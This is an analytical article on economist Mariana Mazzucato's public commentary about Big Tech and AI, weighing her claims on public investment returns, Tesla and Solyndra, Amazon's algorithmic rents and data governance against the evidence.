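# Mariana Mazzucato's talks and interviews on AI and Big Tech, 2019–2025

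## Mazzucato's career and her public appearances on technology

Mariana Mazzucato is an innovation economist at University College London (UCL) who studies where new technologies come from, who takes the early risks and who ends up with the profits. Her best-known argument is that governments make many of the riskiest early investments and should share in the returns and have a say in what the technology is for. She has applied this argument to medicines, energy and space and, since about 2018, to digital platforms such as Google and Amazon and then to artificial intelligence. She has made many of her arguments about technology to the public in talks, podcasts and press interviews, alongside her papers and newspaper columns.

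Mazzucato took an early interest in technology companies. Her curriculum vitae of May 2025 lists a doctorate from the New School for Social Research in New York (1999) and several papers on unstable market shares and volatile share prices (Mazzucato, 2025). In one, from 2002, she asked whether the personal computer industry was a "new economy" or just an industry at an early stage. She taught at the Open University, moved to the University of Sussex in 2011 and joined UCL in 2017, where she founded the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, which she directs.

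Most of the terms she uses in the interviews come from her books. The title of *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) is her name for governments that invest in innovation before private investors will. Its most famous example is the publicly funded technology inside the smartphone. *The Value of Everything* (2018) is about which activities create wealth and which merely capture it. In *Mission Economy* (2021), she uses the Apollo moon landing as a model for "missions", concrete public goals with a deadline that many sectors must work together to reach. *The Big Con* (2023), written with Rosie Collington, attacks governments' reliance on consultancies.

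Politicians on both the left and the right took up these ideas. According to *Meet the leftish economist with a new story about capitalism* (2019), a New York Times profile, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren drew on Mazzucato's thinking for several policy proposals, including one that would have let the US government receive a return on its pharmaceutical investments. The Republican senator Marco Rubio credited her work several times in his plan for growth. In 2024, British newspapers named her as the inspiration for the "missions" of Keir Starmer's Labour government. She was unimpressed with the result. "You can't just name-check a book, you've got to read it," she said of Starmer in an interview with the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan for his media company Zeteo.

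Mazzucato has held several dozen advisory posts. She was special adviser to the European Union's research commissioner from 2017 to 2019, chaired the World Health Organization's Council on the Economics of Health for All, and has sat on the South African president's economic council since 2019. The only post on her CV with AI in its name is her membership, since 2024, of UNESCO's High Level Expert Group on Ecosystem Level AI Governance. Her work on platforms goes back further. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, funded projects on digital rents and competition policy in 2020–2021 and on Big Tech, algorithmic rents and data governance in 2022, and the Rockefeller Foundation funded one on algorithmic power.

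### Market failure, market shaping and value

Mazzucato explained her main terms to the writer Kurt Andersen on his podcast *The World as You'll Know It*. The episode, *How Governments Can Shape Technology*, is listed in the podcast directory Podknife under 28 September 2021. According to the transcript from Aventine, the podcast's publisher, Andersen took "market failure" to mean something like the collapse and rescue of the American car industry, and Mazzucato corrected him.

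Economists start from an ideal market that is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A market failure occurs when a real market falls short of this and produces too much or too little of something. Mazzucato's example was research. Suppose a project costs a company 10 million pounds, earns it 8 million, and brings 7 million in benefits to other firms that learn from it. Society would gain 5 million, but the company would lose 2 million, so it does not go ahead. The usual remedy is for government to fund or subsidise the research and otherwise leave the market alone.

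Mazzucato does not deny that such failures exist, but she complains that governments which see their job as repairing them "will always be too little, too late". She wants them to practise market shaping, which means setting the direction in which a market develops. Her main instrument for this is the mission, and she told Andersen about the European goal of 100 carbon-neutral cities by 2030, which grew partly out of her work for the European Commission. The goal is specific enough to check in 2030, unlike an aim such as "tackling climate change", and it involves construction, transport and food as well as energy. Governments would then write their grants, loans and purchasing contracts to reward whoever helps to reach it. She added that countries and cities should choose the missions with the people concerned, and that the choice was not hers to make as an economist.

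It is debatable how far Mazzucato's view departs from ordinary economics. She herself describes defence and public knowledge as public goods that companies undersupply. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that funded the early internet, produced both, so a conventional economist can explain the internet as a well-corrected market failure, without a new theory. Her better point is about the direction of spending. The research example above explains why companies spend too little on research in general, but it doesn't help a minister decide whether the next billion should go to batteries, vaccines or software. Somebody has to choose, and Mazzucato wants governments to do so openly and to build up the staff and skills to do it well.

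She also thinks the narrower view damages the governments that hold it, because officials who believe they may only patch up markets avoid risks and hand their core work to contractors. "And then the inefficiency of big government becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy," she told the New Zealand magazine the Listener, in an interview carried by the NZ Herald. Speaking to Strickler in *Professor Mariana Mazzucato on how to create value*, she described the alternative as a state that is an "investor of first resort".

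Mazzucato most often criticizes the platforms by distinguishing value creation from value extraction. Creating value means adding to what the economy produces, while extracting it means taking an income out of proportion to one's contribution, usually by controlling something that others need. Economists call the surplus a rent. She told Andersen that Google and Amazon had moved from creating value towards extracting it. She argued that their rankings had at first shown people what they were searching for, but now showed what the company wanted them to see. By then she was calling the resulting income "algorithmic rents", a term she developed into a theory in later papers.

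She cited Adam Smith as a predecessor who "called rents theft". Smith was milder, writing in *The Wealth of Nations* that landlords "love to reap where they never sowed". A larger problem is that showing a company takes more than it contributes requires a measure of its contribution other than the price customers or advertisers pay, and conventional economics uses that price as the measure. She gave Andersen a comparison of the old Google with the new, which is reasonable evidence that something changed but does not show how much of Google's income is rent.

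### The interviews, Davos and Web Summit

Press interest in Mazzucato rose sharply in 2019. Quartz profiled her on 22 July, two days before she spoke at the TED summit in Edinburgh about what economic value is and who creates it. Wired followed on 8 October and the New York Times on 26 November. All three headlines are about capitalism rather than technology.

The broadcasts are harder to sort by subject, because their titles do not show whether they covered platforms or AI. Mazzucato appeared on *Sway*, the New York Times podcast of the technology journalist Kara Swisher, in March 2021. Mazzucato (2022) put it first in *Some of the best podcasts I've enjoyed doing* and linked to the newspaper's page of 15 March. She spoke at Google the same year, but her CV gives no title or link for the talk. The CV also lists the BBC's *HARDtalk* (27 January 2022), the podcast of the marketing professor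 Scott Galloway (15 September 2022), and an interview with Martin Wolf of the Financial Times titled "Can the state innovate?" (30 December 2024). In February 2025 she returned to Swisher's show with the economists Oren Cass and Paul Krugman to discuss "Trumponomics".

The Andersen interview is better documented, since the full text exists. Most of it concerns public investment and the moon landing, but a long middle section covers Google, Amazon and Facebook. Mazzucato agreed that governments should regulate such companies as utilities but objected to starting the conversation with regulation, because that concedes that the companies created the value on their own. She mentioned AI in passing as another technology with military funding, and discussed it directly only near the end, when Andersen asked whether it was overhyped. She called it a general-purpose technology, one that changes production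 across the whole economy.

On 10 February 2025, Project Syndicate, a distributor of opinion columns, held an event at the AI Action Summit, a gathering of governments and companies in Paris. The programme, Project Syndicate's *AI Action Summit*, lists Mazzucato on a panel devoted to AI in the public interest, with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, Ren Ito of the Japanese company Sakana AI, and Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation. They were due to discuss how to make the fruits of the private investment boom serve the public. The session was scheduled for forty minutes, including questions from journalists. The programme is good evidence that the organisers expected Mazzucato to attend, but there is no transcript or recording of what she said.

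Mazzucato has a long association with the World Economic Forum, which holds its annual meeting in Davos. She sat on its Stewardship Board from 2019 to 2022 and joined the advisory board of its Centre for the New Economy and Society in 2024. There is no record of her speaking on a Davos panel about AI. Her CV lists a Forum talk in 2022 without giving its title. Her website lists a Forum appearance on 18 January 2024, during that year's meeting, on finance and the misdirection of resources.

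Most of her comments about Davos are critical. While still on the Stewardship Board, she told Andersen that German steelmakers had cleaned up their production because a government loan required it, not because the industry "went to the World Economic Forum in Davos and talked about purpose". She made the same complaint in *History Marches Past Davos* (Mazzucato, 2026), arguing that the pledges companies make there are theatre without binding conditions.

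Mazzucato's CV lists no talk at Web Summit, the technology conference held each year in Lisbon. The CV includes only a selection of her talks, so she may have spoken there, but attributing a Web Summit speech to her would require a recording or a programme.

### From platforms to AI

Her writings fill some of the gaps between the interviews and help date her change of subject. In her column for the Paris summit, "Resisting Digital Feudalism", Mazzucato warned that AI could become "another rent-extracting machine" and recommended EuroStack, a proposal for European cloud computing, chips, data and AI run as public goods. Project Syndicate published the column three days before the panel, so it is the best available guide to what she probably argued there. The same week, Mazzucato and Valletti (2025) discussed Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, with its multibillion-pound public investment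 and £14 billion in commitments from technology firms.

| Date | Work or appearance | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | "Let's make private data into a public good" | Platform data | Article |
| 2020 | *Public value and platform governance*, with two co-authors | Platforms | Working paper |
| 28 September 2021 | Kurt Andersen's podcast | Platforms, with some AI | Audio and publisher's transcript |
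| 2022 | *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*, with three co-authors | AI | Working paper |
| 28 February 2024 | "The Algorithm and its discontents", with Ilan Strauss | Platform harms that AI may worsen | Column |
| 7 February 2025 | "Resisting Digital Feudalism" | AI | Column |
| 10 February 2025 | Panel at the Paris AI Action Summit | AI | Programme |
| 12 February 2025 | Column with Tommaso Valletti | Britain's AI plan | Column |
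| 2025, day uncertain | Mehdi Hasan's interview for Zeteo | Why breaking up Big Tech is not enough | Summary; full video for paying subscribers |

Mazzucato moved gradually from platforms to AI, largely by applying the same argument to the new technology. The turning point was the 2024 column, which describes AI as something that could worsen harms the platforms already cause. Her journal articles lagged behind her working papers and columns. She lists several on platforms, especially Amazon, but none with AI in its title. When she speaks about rents in AI, she is therefore extending findings about search and shopping to a business that works differently, and she needs separate evidence to support that.

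AI also takes up less of Mazzucato's public life than the events of February 2025 might suggest. Her website lists about thirty television appearances between February 2023 and April 2025, when chatbots became a mass product, and none has a title about AI or a technology company. Among the titles that name a subject, British economic policy is the most common. The latest items on the website's *Digital* page are four interviews and articles from September 2026. Judging by their titles, they concern the common good economy, collective power and governments that apply her ideas wrongly.

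Many of Mazzucato's talks and interviews exist only as audio or video. Her CV links most of the podcasts to Apple's directory and four of the lectures to YouTube, but gives no link for three other lectures. Anyone who wants to quote her exactly often has to listen to the recording or rely on automatic captions and transcripts made by strangers. Aventine published a transcript of the Andersen episode, and Strickler and Pitchfork Economics, the investor Nick Hanauer's podcast, published transcripts of theirs. Even these can contain errors. In Aventine's, she cites "Shoshana Zubov" on surveillance capitalism, where she plainly meant the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff.

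## Public risk and private reward

Mazzucato argues that companies owe the public a return on digital technology and AI. She says public bodies funded the early, riskiest stages, and companies came in later and took returns out of proportion to their part. In her view, those who share a risk should share the reward. She asked Andersen, "if you're taking all the risks, why are the rewards going private?" Her historical claims are easier to check than the principle of sharing rewards, and someone could accept all of them and still reject the principle.

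### Smartphones and Google's algorithm

In Aventine's transcript, Mazzucato credits public bodies with smartphone technologies including the internet, GPS, the touchscreen and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and tells Andersen that without the US government "we would have stupid phones". She gives Hasan the same list in her Zeteo interview and adds that Elon Musk does not say thank you enough for the public support his companies received.

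The list is largely accurate. DARPA funded the early internet and the research project behind Siri, which Apple bought as a start-up in 2010. Apple's touchscreen technology came partly from publicly supported research at the University of Delaware. Mazzucato credits the Navy with GPS, which was a joint military programme under the Air Force, but taxpayers funded it either way. The list doesn't establish how much anyone owes, though. A phone would be just as useless without its batteries, processors and software, many of them from private laboratories, so supplying one indispensable input does not entitle anyone to the whole profit.

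Mazzucato tells Andersen that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research, funded Google's algorithm. NSF's *On the Origins of Google* (2004) supports most of this. In 1994 the Digital Library Initiative, which NSF led on behalf of several agencies, made its first six awards. One went to a Stanford project under professors Hector Garcia-Molina and Terry Winograd, which supported Larry Page, then a graduate student. Page realised that a link to a web page is evidence that someone thought the page worth visiting. Sergey Brin, who held an NSF fellowship, joined him, and together they developed PageRank, which ranks a page highly if many highly ranked pages link to it. The project and some industrial contributors paid for the equipment. The Association of American Universities puts the Stanford grant at $4.5 million, only a portion of which went to the two students'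 work.

Public money supported the invention, but the NSF did not commission a search algorithm, and Mazzucato was wrong to tell Andersen that the grant was "given to Sergey Brin and his partner". None of the early proposals explicitly included research into the web. According to Stanford Magazine's *Net Assets*, Stanford's proposal did not mention the internet.

Mazzucato suggested that the grant could have included a clause sending part of any profits over "X billion" back to a public fund. A general threshold like this would not have required anyone to foresee Google. But the clause would have had to bind a company that did not yet exist, and the practical way to do that is through the patent. Stanford, a private university, used its PageRank patent to secure an equity return for itself from publicly funded research. It licensed the patent to Google in exchange for shares, which it sold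 for $336 million in 2005.

### Shares, public funds and a citizens' dividend

Mazzucato's first remedy is for governments to take shares in the companies they back, as a venture capitalist would. Her profit threshold is an alternative for grants made before there is a company to own. The money from either could go into a public fund. In *Final Word*, a column for GlobalCapital, she added public banks that would share in the rewards of what they finance. In *The Entrepreneurial State and Public Options*, Mazzucato and Li discussed a return in kind, in which the government provides goods at a fixed price alongside private ones. They extended this idea to the benefits of big data and AI.

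When Andersen asked whether machines might leave too few good jobs, Mazzucato said that a universal basic income "seems like a handout" and that she would rather call it a citizen's dividend, which could be the same amount of money in the same form. By November 2023 the term was "citizens' share", according to the summary of DP Tribune's *The public sector funded a lot of technological innovation* (2023).

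Replacing a basic income with a dividend would change the policy as well as the name, because a dividend rises and falls with the investments behind it instead of guaranteeing a minimum. Alaska's dividend, which Andersen offered as a model and Mazzucato welcomed, varies from year to year.

In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion in unpaid semiconductor grants into a 10% stake in Intel. According to *Wind of change*, in the newsletter betterthanrandom, it paid $20.47 a share and the price later reached about $120. That is a paper gain of roughly $43 billion, which is large for a public investor but amounts to a one-time gain of about $125 per American. The stake carries no votes or board seats, so the government got the return without the say in the company's direction that Mazzucato also wants.

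The grants came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which already had a version of her threshold. In *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, an excerpt from her book *The Common Good Economy*, Mazzucato (2026) points out that companies with projects above $150 million had to share profits above a certain level with the government. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Common Good Economy* (2026) describes a much smaller public fund of £30 million in the London borough of Camden. The fund grew out of a commission Mazzucato co-chaired. It offers loans and equity to local enterprises, and residents help decide where the money goes.

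### Tesla and Solyndra

Mazzucato's main evidence that governments should take shares in the companies they fund is a pair of loans from the Obama years. She told Andersen that the Department of Energy backed Tesla with $465 million and Solyndra, a maker of solar panels, with $500 million. Solyndra went bankrupt and taxpayers covered the loss. Tesla succeeded, but the government had asked for three million shares only if the company failed to repay. If it had asked for the shares in the event of success, she said, the rise in their price from $9 in 2009 to $90 in 2013 "would have more than paid back the Solyndra loss" and funded the next round of investment.

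On her own figures this is wrong:

3 million × ($90 − $9) = $243 million

That is about half of what Solyndra cost.

Her account of the terms is also only partly right. The government held warrants, which are options to buy shares at a fixed price. Quartz's *Tesla’s loan payback deprives US of stock options worth $270 million* says they were meant to hedge the taxpayers' risk and give them a potential payoff if Tesla did well. But the warrants would have become exercisable only from 2018, and only in proportion to what Tesla still owed. Tesla did well enough to repay the loan early, in May 2013, which cancelled them. The government would have profited only if Tesla had prospered and still owed money in 2018 or later.

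In the 2026 excerpt, Mazzucato repeats the $9 figure and says the shares ranged between $258 and $479 in 2013. Tesla never reached $200 that year, so those prices can't be from 2013, though her conclusion would hold if they were. They look like prices from the mid-2020s, after two splits had turned each old share into fifteen. The $90 she gave Andersen fits Quartz's valuation. The $9 is not a market price, since Tesla wasn't publicly listed until 2010.

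Her conclusion would hold if the government had taken a larger stake or kept it a little longer. Slate's *Actually, the U.S. Government’s Investment in Tesla Was a Disaster* (2013) made a better version of the argument. Musk had received 11% of the company for a $38 million loan the year before the government made its far larger loan, so the government could have demanded at least as much. An 11% share was worth $1.4 billion in May 2013.

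| Stake | Share price | Approximate gain | Compared with a $500 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million shares, as Mazzucato told Andersen | $9 to $90 | $243 million | About half |
| 6.2 million shares | $9 to $90 | $500 million | Breaks even |
| 3 million shares, held until autumn 2013 | $9 to $176 | $500 million | Breaks even |
| 11% of the company, as Slate proposed | May 2013 price | $1.4 billion | Nearly three times |
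| 3 million shares, held to the mid-2020s (45 million after splits) | $258 | $11.6 billion | About 23 times |

The last row depends heavily on hindsight. Few finance ministers would have held a volatile car company's shares for fifteen years, and a government that had sold at $90 would have looked prudent.

Taxpayers earned little from the Tesla loan. Slate counted $12 million in interest, and InsideEVs' *Tesla Repays Entire DoE Loan, Taxpayers MAKE $26 Million On The Deal* added about $14 million in exit payments. But a lender can cover its losses with interest from the whole portfolio, and Fortune's *Obama's energy loan program is no boondoggle after all* (2013) said the programme as a whole had a viable path to profit. It still recommended building in a share of the upside.

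Private investors also took a risk on Tesla before the government did. In its statement on the repayment, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Pays Off Government Loan 9 Years Early* (2013), the company said that it had relied entirely on private money for its first seven years and had already brought a sports car to market. According to Tesla (2013), the loan programme required good financial health, and the company had to raise matching private capital. Slate would reply that the government still put in more than all the earlier investors combined. That is a good reason to ask for shares, but Tesla remains an odd example of the state going first.

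The Department of Energy was also less passive than Mazzucato's story suggests. According to Tesla's annual report for 2010, the company would be in default if Musk and his affiliates let their holdings fall below 65% of what they had owned at the time of the loan. This condition applied until a year after the Model S project was complete. Officials could evidently negotiate like investors when they wanted to keep a founder in place. They could also have negotiated over the return, by asking for warrants that survived early repayment.

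### The critics and her replies

In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), Alberto Mingardi and Deirdre McCloskey dispute Mazzucato's history, arguing that she credits governments with results that no official intended. The officials behind the early internet wanted to connect researchers' computers, and it took many commercial experiments to turn that network into something the public would pay for. Mingardi and McCloskey argue that funding an input does not make the state an entrepreneur, because an entrepreneur judges what people will want and loses money if that judgement is wrong.

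Mazzucato concedes part of this. She told Andersen that DARPA "didn't care about the Internet" but did care about the problem it solved. In 2026 she added that DARPA had actively shaped the direction and pace of innovation. The origins of Google fit Mingardi and McCloskey's objection better, since nobody planned a search engine. But the objection weakens her belief that governments can steer technology more than her claim for a public return, because investors own their shares even if they bought them for a bad reason.

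*Questioning the Entrepreneurial State* (2022), a collection edited by Karl Wennberg and Christian Sandström, examines cases where public support failed. Jonas Grafström writes about China's rush to build wind turbines, which produced disappointingly little electricity. Sandström and Carl Alm look at Swedish public support for ethanol and biogas, where plants struggled to cover their costs. The internet and GPS are examples chosen after they had succeeded, so they don't show how often public investments succeed.

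Mazzucato replies that venture capitalists also fail most of the time and make their money from the few investments that succeed. On this view, Solyndra was a normal loss, and the mistake was to forgo the gain on Tesla. This is a fair answer to people who treat one bankruptcy as proof that governments can't invest, but it doesn't answer the criticism in Wennberg and Sandström's book. Showing that a portfolio's gains exceed its losses requires counting all the investments, and Mazzucato's interviews offer memorable cases but no such count.

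A simpler objection is that the public already gets its return through taxes. A 21% corporate tax is rather like a non-voting 21% share in every company's profits, and employees and shareholders also pay tax. Consumers benefit too. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. If that is roughly right, it is hard to argue that innovators in general take too much, although an average over half a century is weak evidence about Google.

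To the objection that companies already repay the public through taxes, Mazzucato answered in *The Entrepreneurial State* that companies such as Apple go to great lengths to avoid them. A better answer is that a company pays the same rate whether the public backed it or not, and the money goes to the treasury as a whole. The agency that lost $500 million on Solyndra therefore had a scandal to explain and no visible gain to offset it, which shares in companies that succeeded would have provided. Such gains would help maintain political support for public investment, even if taxes repay the public in full.

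The hosts of the *Capitalisn't* podcast raised a different worry in September 2026. In the transcript in Chicago Booth Review's *Can Capitalism Serve the Common Good?*, the economist Luigi Zingales says that the government Mazzucato wants to put in charge of redesigning markets "keeps getting captured" by the companies concerned. Mazzucato argues there that contracts should include the public's terms from the start, so that governments "stop having to pick up the mess ex post". Setting terms early does help in one way, because a start-up has fewer lobbyists than a large company, but a captured government will write a bad contract whenever it writes one.

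Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about giving the US government a 5% stake and wants other AI companies to follow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Tech Policy Press' *Is the age of purely private-sector AI coming to an end* suggests that companies may offer a small stake because it could cost them less than antitrust action or strict regulation. A government with a stake in OpenAI would also lose money whenever it regulated the company harshly. Senator Bernie Sanders has instead proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). The tax would not depend on companies volunteering shares, but it would come long after the public investments Mazzucato describes, and she would rather governments agreed the terms before investing.

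### Private money in today's AI

The 2026 excerpt expands on Mazzucato's passing remark to Andersen about the public origins of AI. In the 1970s DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the Stanford Research Institute to work on speech recognition systems that could handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and it continued to fund language and learning technologies through the 1980s and 1990s. Mazzucato calls the early results near-human, which is generous, since the best system required speakers to use a restricted grammar. Her history is otherwise sound, though it omits some evidence that would support her argument. The US Navy funded early neural networks in the 1950s, and Canadian public money kept the field going in the 2000s when few companies were interested.

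Since then, the balance has shifted far toward private companies. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies' combined capital spending would rise 77% from about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of that goes to AI, but the 2025 figure is about 45 times NSF's annual budget of around $9 billion.

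Mazzucato could fairly say that this fits the pattern she describes, in which companies invest heavily once the state has shown that something works. But the late stage of AI is also expensive and risky. If demand disappoints, the companies' shareholders and lenders will take most of the loss, so under her rule that those who share a risk should share the reward, they are entitled to a large part of the profits. The public has a claim too, based on a contribution that was early and essential but financially tiny by comparison.

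She has never said how large that claim should be. Tesla was a simpler case because there was one loan, one company and a share price. For AI, someone would have to value decades of grants to universities in several countries, whose results any company was free to use. A new contract avoids this problem because a government can set its terms before it provides money, land or computing power. The excerpt proposes that publicly funded institutions keep a stake "through equity, licensing or public data ownership". Of these, data is the only one that governments still have in large amounts.

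## Platform rents and the control of data

Mazzucato argues that the largest platforms now take more out of the economy than they put in, a criticism that could apply even to a company that owed nothing to public research. "Rents and profits are not the same thing," she says in Aventine's transcript of the Andersen interview. Profit can be a fair reward for a contribution, while rent is more than the contribution merits. Her examples are companies that charge fees or insert themselves between buyers and sellers.

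Suppose a company earns £25 million a year on £100 million from investors, who would take their money elsewhere if it earned less than £10 million. The accounts record the full £25 million as profit, but the company needs only £10 million of it to keep going. The other £15 million is rent if the company earns it because customers and suppliers have nowhere else to go. If the company earns it by having a better product, and rivals will catch up within a few years, economists call it a quasi-rent, a temporary reward that gives companies a reason to innovate. *Platform and Data Rents*, an article on progress.org, presents whether dominant technology firms earn rents or quasi-rents as the central dispute about their profits and leaves it unresolved.

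### How a ranking earns rent

Mazzucato's 2020 paper *Public value and platform governance* describes two kinds of platform rent. Network monopoly rents come from a network so large that people would lose too much by leaving. Algorithmic rents come from a platform's control over what its users see. Mazzucato later developed algorithmic rents into a theory of "algorithmic attention rents" with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss.

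Amazon is their main example. It sells far more products than anyone could look through, so shoppers rely on its ranking. At first the company uses relevance, sales and reviews to rank products by how useful they are likely to be. Shoppers come because the ranking saves them time, and sellers come because the shoppers are there. After a while neither group can easily leave. Amazon then sells the best positions, so sellers who used to appear near the top for free have to pay to stay there. They recover some of the cost by raising their prices.

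Many competition lawyers doubt that this can last, since a shopper who gets poor results can reach another shop with one click. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024), in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, reply that people do not search that carefully. Shoppers "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on the first option that is good enough, so many will take an advertisement if it appears first.

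The theory also offers a way to detect the rent. In the lecture slides *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, Strauss (2024) uses the "organic" ranking, the order of results when nobody has paid, as the benchmark. The further the paid results depart from it, the more the platform is exploiting its users' attention. In 2021, Mazzucato lacked a measure of what a platform contributes that didn't rely on the price its customers pay. This comparison gives her one, though it is imperfect because Amazon also designs the organic ranking and could skew it.

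### The evidence from Amazon

In *Behind the clicks* (2024), Rock, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato tested the theory on more than 2,000 searches on Amazon's marketplace. They looked at the three products that shoppers clicked most after each search and estimated how far price, quality and position on the screen accounted for the clicks.

Position mattered a great deal. Four of the five most prominent results were typically advertisements, and shoppers paid less attention to price and relevance in those five places. Among the most-clicked products, advertisements were on average 17% more expensive and one-third less relevant than organic results. In the working paper, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023) had gone further and found that neither a higher price nor lower relevance significantly swayed shoppers' decisions in the top five places. In the published article, relevance still strongly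 predicts clicks.

The study counts clicks rather than purchases, and a higher price may mean a better product. Its sample also leaves out the advertisements that shoppers ignored, and they may have ignored many. *Online consumers shy away from sponsored product listings, study finds* (2023), a university press release, describes research by Mingyu Joo and colleagues, who found that shoppers on an online marketplace tended to avoid sponsored listings. The two findings are compatible if people skip most advertisements but still click on those at the top of the page.

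Yu's larger study, *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (2024), found a similar result on prices but a more complicated one on harm. Yu collected the first page of results for several thousand popular search terms, six times a day over two months in 2022. About 12 of the 60 positions on a page were sponsored. Sellers bid for these positions in an auction, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. The top sponsored products cost 16% more than comparable organic ones, and shoppers generally valued them less.

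Yu then modelled shoppers, sellers and Amazon to estimate what would happen if organic results replaced all the advertisements. The answer depends on how Amazon sets its commission, the percentage it takes from each sale, which was 15% or 17% for most of the products.

| Effect of removing advertisements | If the commission stays the same | If Amazon resets the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Commission rate | No change | Up 4.7 percentage points |
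| Benefit to shoppers | Up 12.6% | Down 4.3% |
| Sellers' profits | Up 14.1% | Down 8.4% |

Removing advertisements benefits shoppers and sellers only if Amazon cannot recover the money in another way. Advertising also helps new products that the organic ranking does not yet have enough data to place, a use Mazzucato rarely mentions. Yu found that shoppers and sellers would do best with some advertisements, but fewer than Amazon shows now.

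These results support Mazzucato's belief that Amazon has power over its sellers, since without it Amazon could not raise its commission by nearly five points and keep those sellers. But they also suggest that advertising is only one way Amazon can use that power, and that a rule that covers only the ranking could leave everyone but Amazon worse off.

Neither study shows how much of Amazon's income is rent or covers other platforms in much detail. A similar test might work for Google, which also mixes paid and organic results. Facebook's feed would be harder to test because its users have not searched for anything and there is no obvious right answer to compare with what they see.

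### Break-ups, disclosure and regulation

Mazzucato told Hasan that breaking up the big technology companies could leave "a lot of little value extraction machines". If advertising pays for a platform, each company split from it will have the same reason to fill the screen with advertisements. Her co-author Strauss writes that more competition is unlikely to solve many of the harms people see online.

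Cory Doctorow (2026), in *Inefficiency is bad, actually*, objects to judging monopolies by how well they perform. He argues that the older case against them was about power, and that it applied even to a company that became a monopoly by making the best products and paying the best wages. By that reasoning, a smaller company is an improvement even if it still extracts rents, because a regulator or a union can stand up to it. Competition may also improve conduct more than Mazzucato allows. The lawyer Dina Srinivasan, in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), showed that Facebook promised strong privacy while it had rivals such as MySpace, and tracked its users much more closely once those rivals had faded. People sometimes leave a service they distrust if there is another one to join, even though shoppers who settle for "good enough" may not notice a slightly worse product.

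Mazzucato would start with disclosure. In *Resisting digital feudalism*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' reprint of her column for the Paris summit, she wants governments to make platforms reveal how their algorithms allocate attention and to write this into reporting standards, as with climate change. She reasons that regulators cannot tell value creation from extraction while companies hide how they make their money. Amazon, for instance, did not report advertising separately in its accounts until early 2022, by which time the business was earning more than $30 billion a year. Useful figures might include the share of each page that advertisements fill and the share of clicks they receive.

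Publishing such figures would not force a company to change, but being watched may have some effect. Waldfogel (2024) tracked more than 8 million search listings on 22 of Amazon's national and regional sites from mid-2023 to early 2024, a period of growing antitrust scrutiny. Amazon's own products fell about 10 positions relative to comparable products from other sellers. The timing doesn't prove that scrutiny caused the change. Regulators could also threaten real penalties, so disclosure alone would probably have less effect.

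She also agreed with a proposal by the economist Paul Romer, which Andersen put to her, to tax digital advertising so heavily that companies would look for another business model. Yu's results are grounds for caution here too, because a tax that made advertising less profitable would give Amazon the same reason to raise its commission.

Mazzucato told Andersen that Facebook's most interesting innovations had arguably been in media rather than technology, and that governments could regulate it much as they regulate the BBC, where "you're not allowed to have fake news". The comparison is good in one respect, because Facebook chooses what to show people, much as an editor does. But the BBC answers for a limited number of programmes that it makes or commissions, while Facebook carries billions of posts by other people. If Facebook were liable for every falsehood, it would have to delete anything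 doubtful, including much that is true. Rules about what it promotes would fit her argument better than rules about everything it carries.

Her view that such companies are also utilities is hard to reconcile with her other remedies. A utility such as a telephone network has to carry everyone's calls whatever their content, whereas a broadcaster is responsible for what it transmits, so Facebook cannot be wholly both. Regulators of utilities also usually accept one dominant supplier and control its prices, but Facebook charges its users nothing. The idea works best for Amazon, where a regulator could cap both the commission and the number of advertisements, so that the company could not make up on one what it lost on the other. Mazzucato has not proposed this in the interviews, but it would be a practical use of her theory.

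### Who should control data

Platforms rank well partly because they hold so much information about their users. In "Let's make private data into a public good", a June 2018 article for MIT Technology Review, Mazzucato suggested that a public repository could own the public's data and sell it to the technology companies. She also wanted the data used to improve public services such as health care and social housing. By 2021 her emphasis had changed, and she told Andersen that people should have a human right to access their own data and keep it private. She hoped that young people would campaign over data as they had over the climate.

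She tends to speak of these as one programme, but they are three separate ideas:

- **A personal right** lets each person see their data and refuse to share it. European law already grants much of this.
- **Collective ownership** lets a group hold its data in common, set rules for its use and bargain with companies over it. This is what people usually mean by a data commons.
- **Public access** lets a government or a researcher use data for a public purpose, even if a private company collected it.

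Personal rights over data can conflict with its collective use. If everyone may refuse to share their data, a health service may end up with records that leave out the people it most needs to reach, but removing that choice would leave little of the personal right. A repository that earns money by selling data also has a reason to sell more than its members would like.

Barcelona tried all three on a small scale. Under Mayor Ada Colau, the city hired Francesca Bria as its chief technology officer and led DECODE, a European project that ran from 2017 to 2019. In one pilot, residents put sensors in their homes to measure noise and air pollution and used an app to decide who could see the readings and in how much detail. The software protected this personal right well. Bria also wrote public access into the city's contracts. Vodafone, the city's telecommunications supplier, had to give the city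 the data it gathered while providing that service, in machine-readable form.

Collective control mattered most when the data was useful. In an earlier sensor project, residents around the Plaça del Sol, a square popular with late-night drinkers, measured the noise and used the results to press the council to act. Their shared record was harder to dismiss than one household's readings would have been. The sensors also picked up the drinkers, who had not consented. It is hard to say whose data that is, which is a problem for any scheme that starts from individual ownership.

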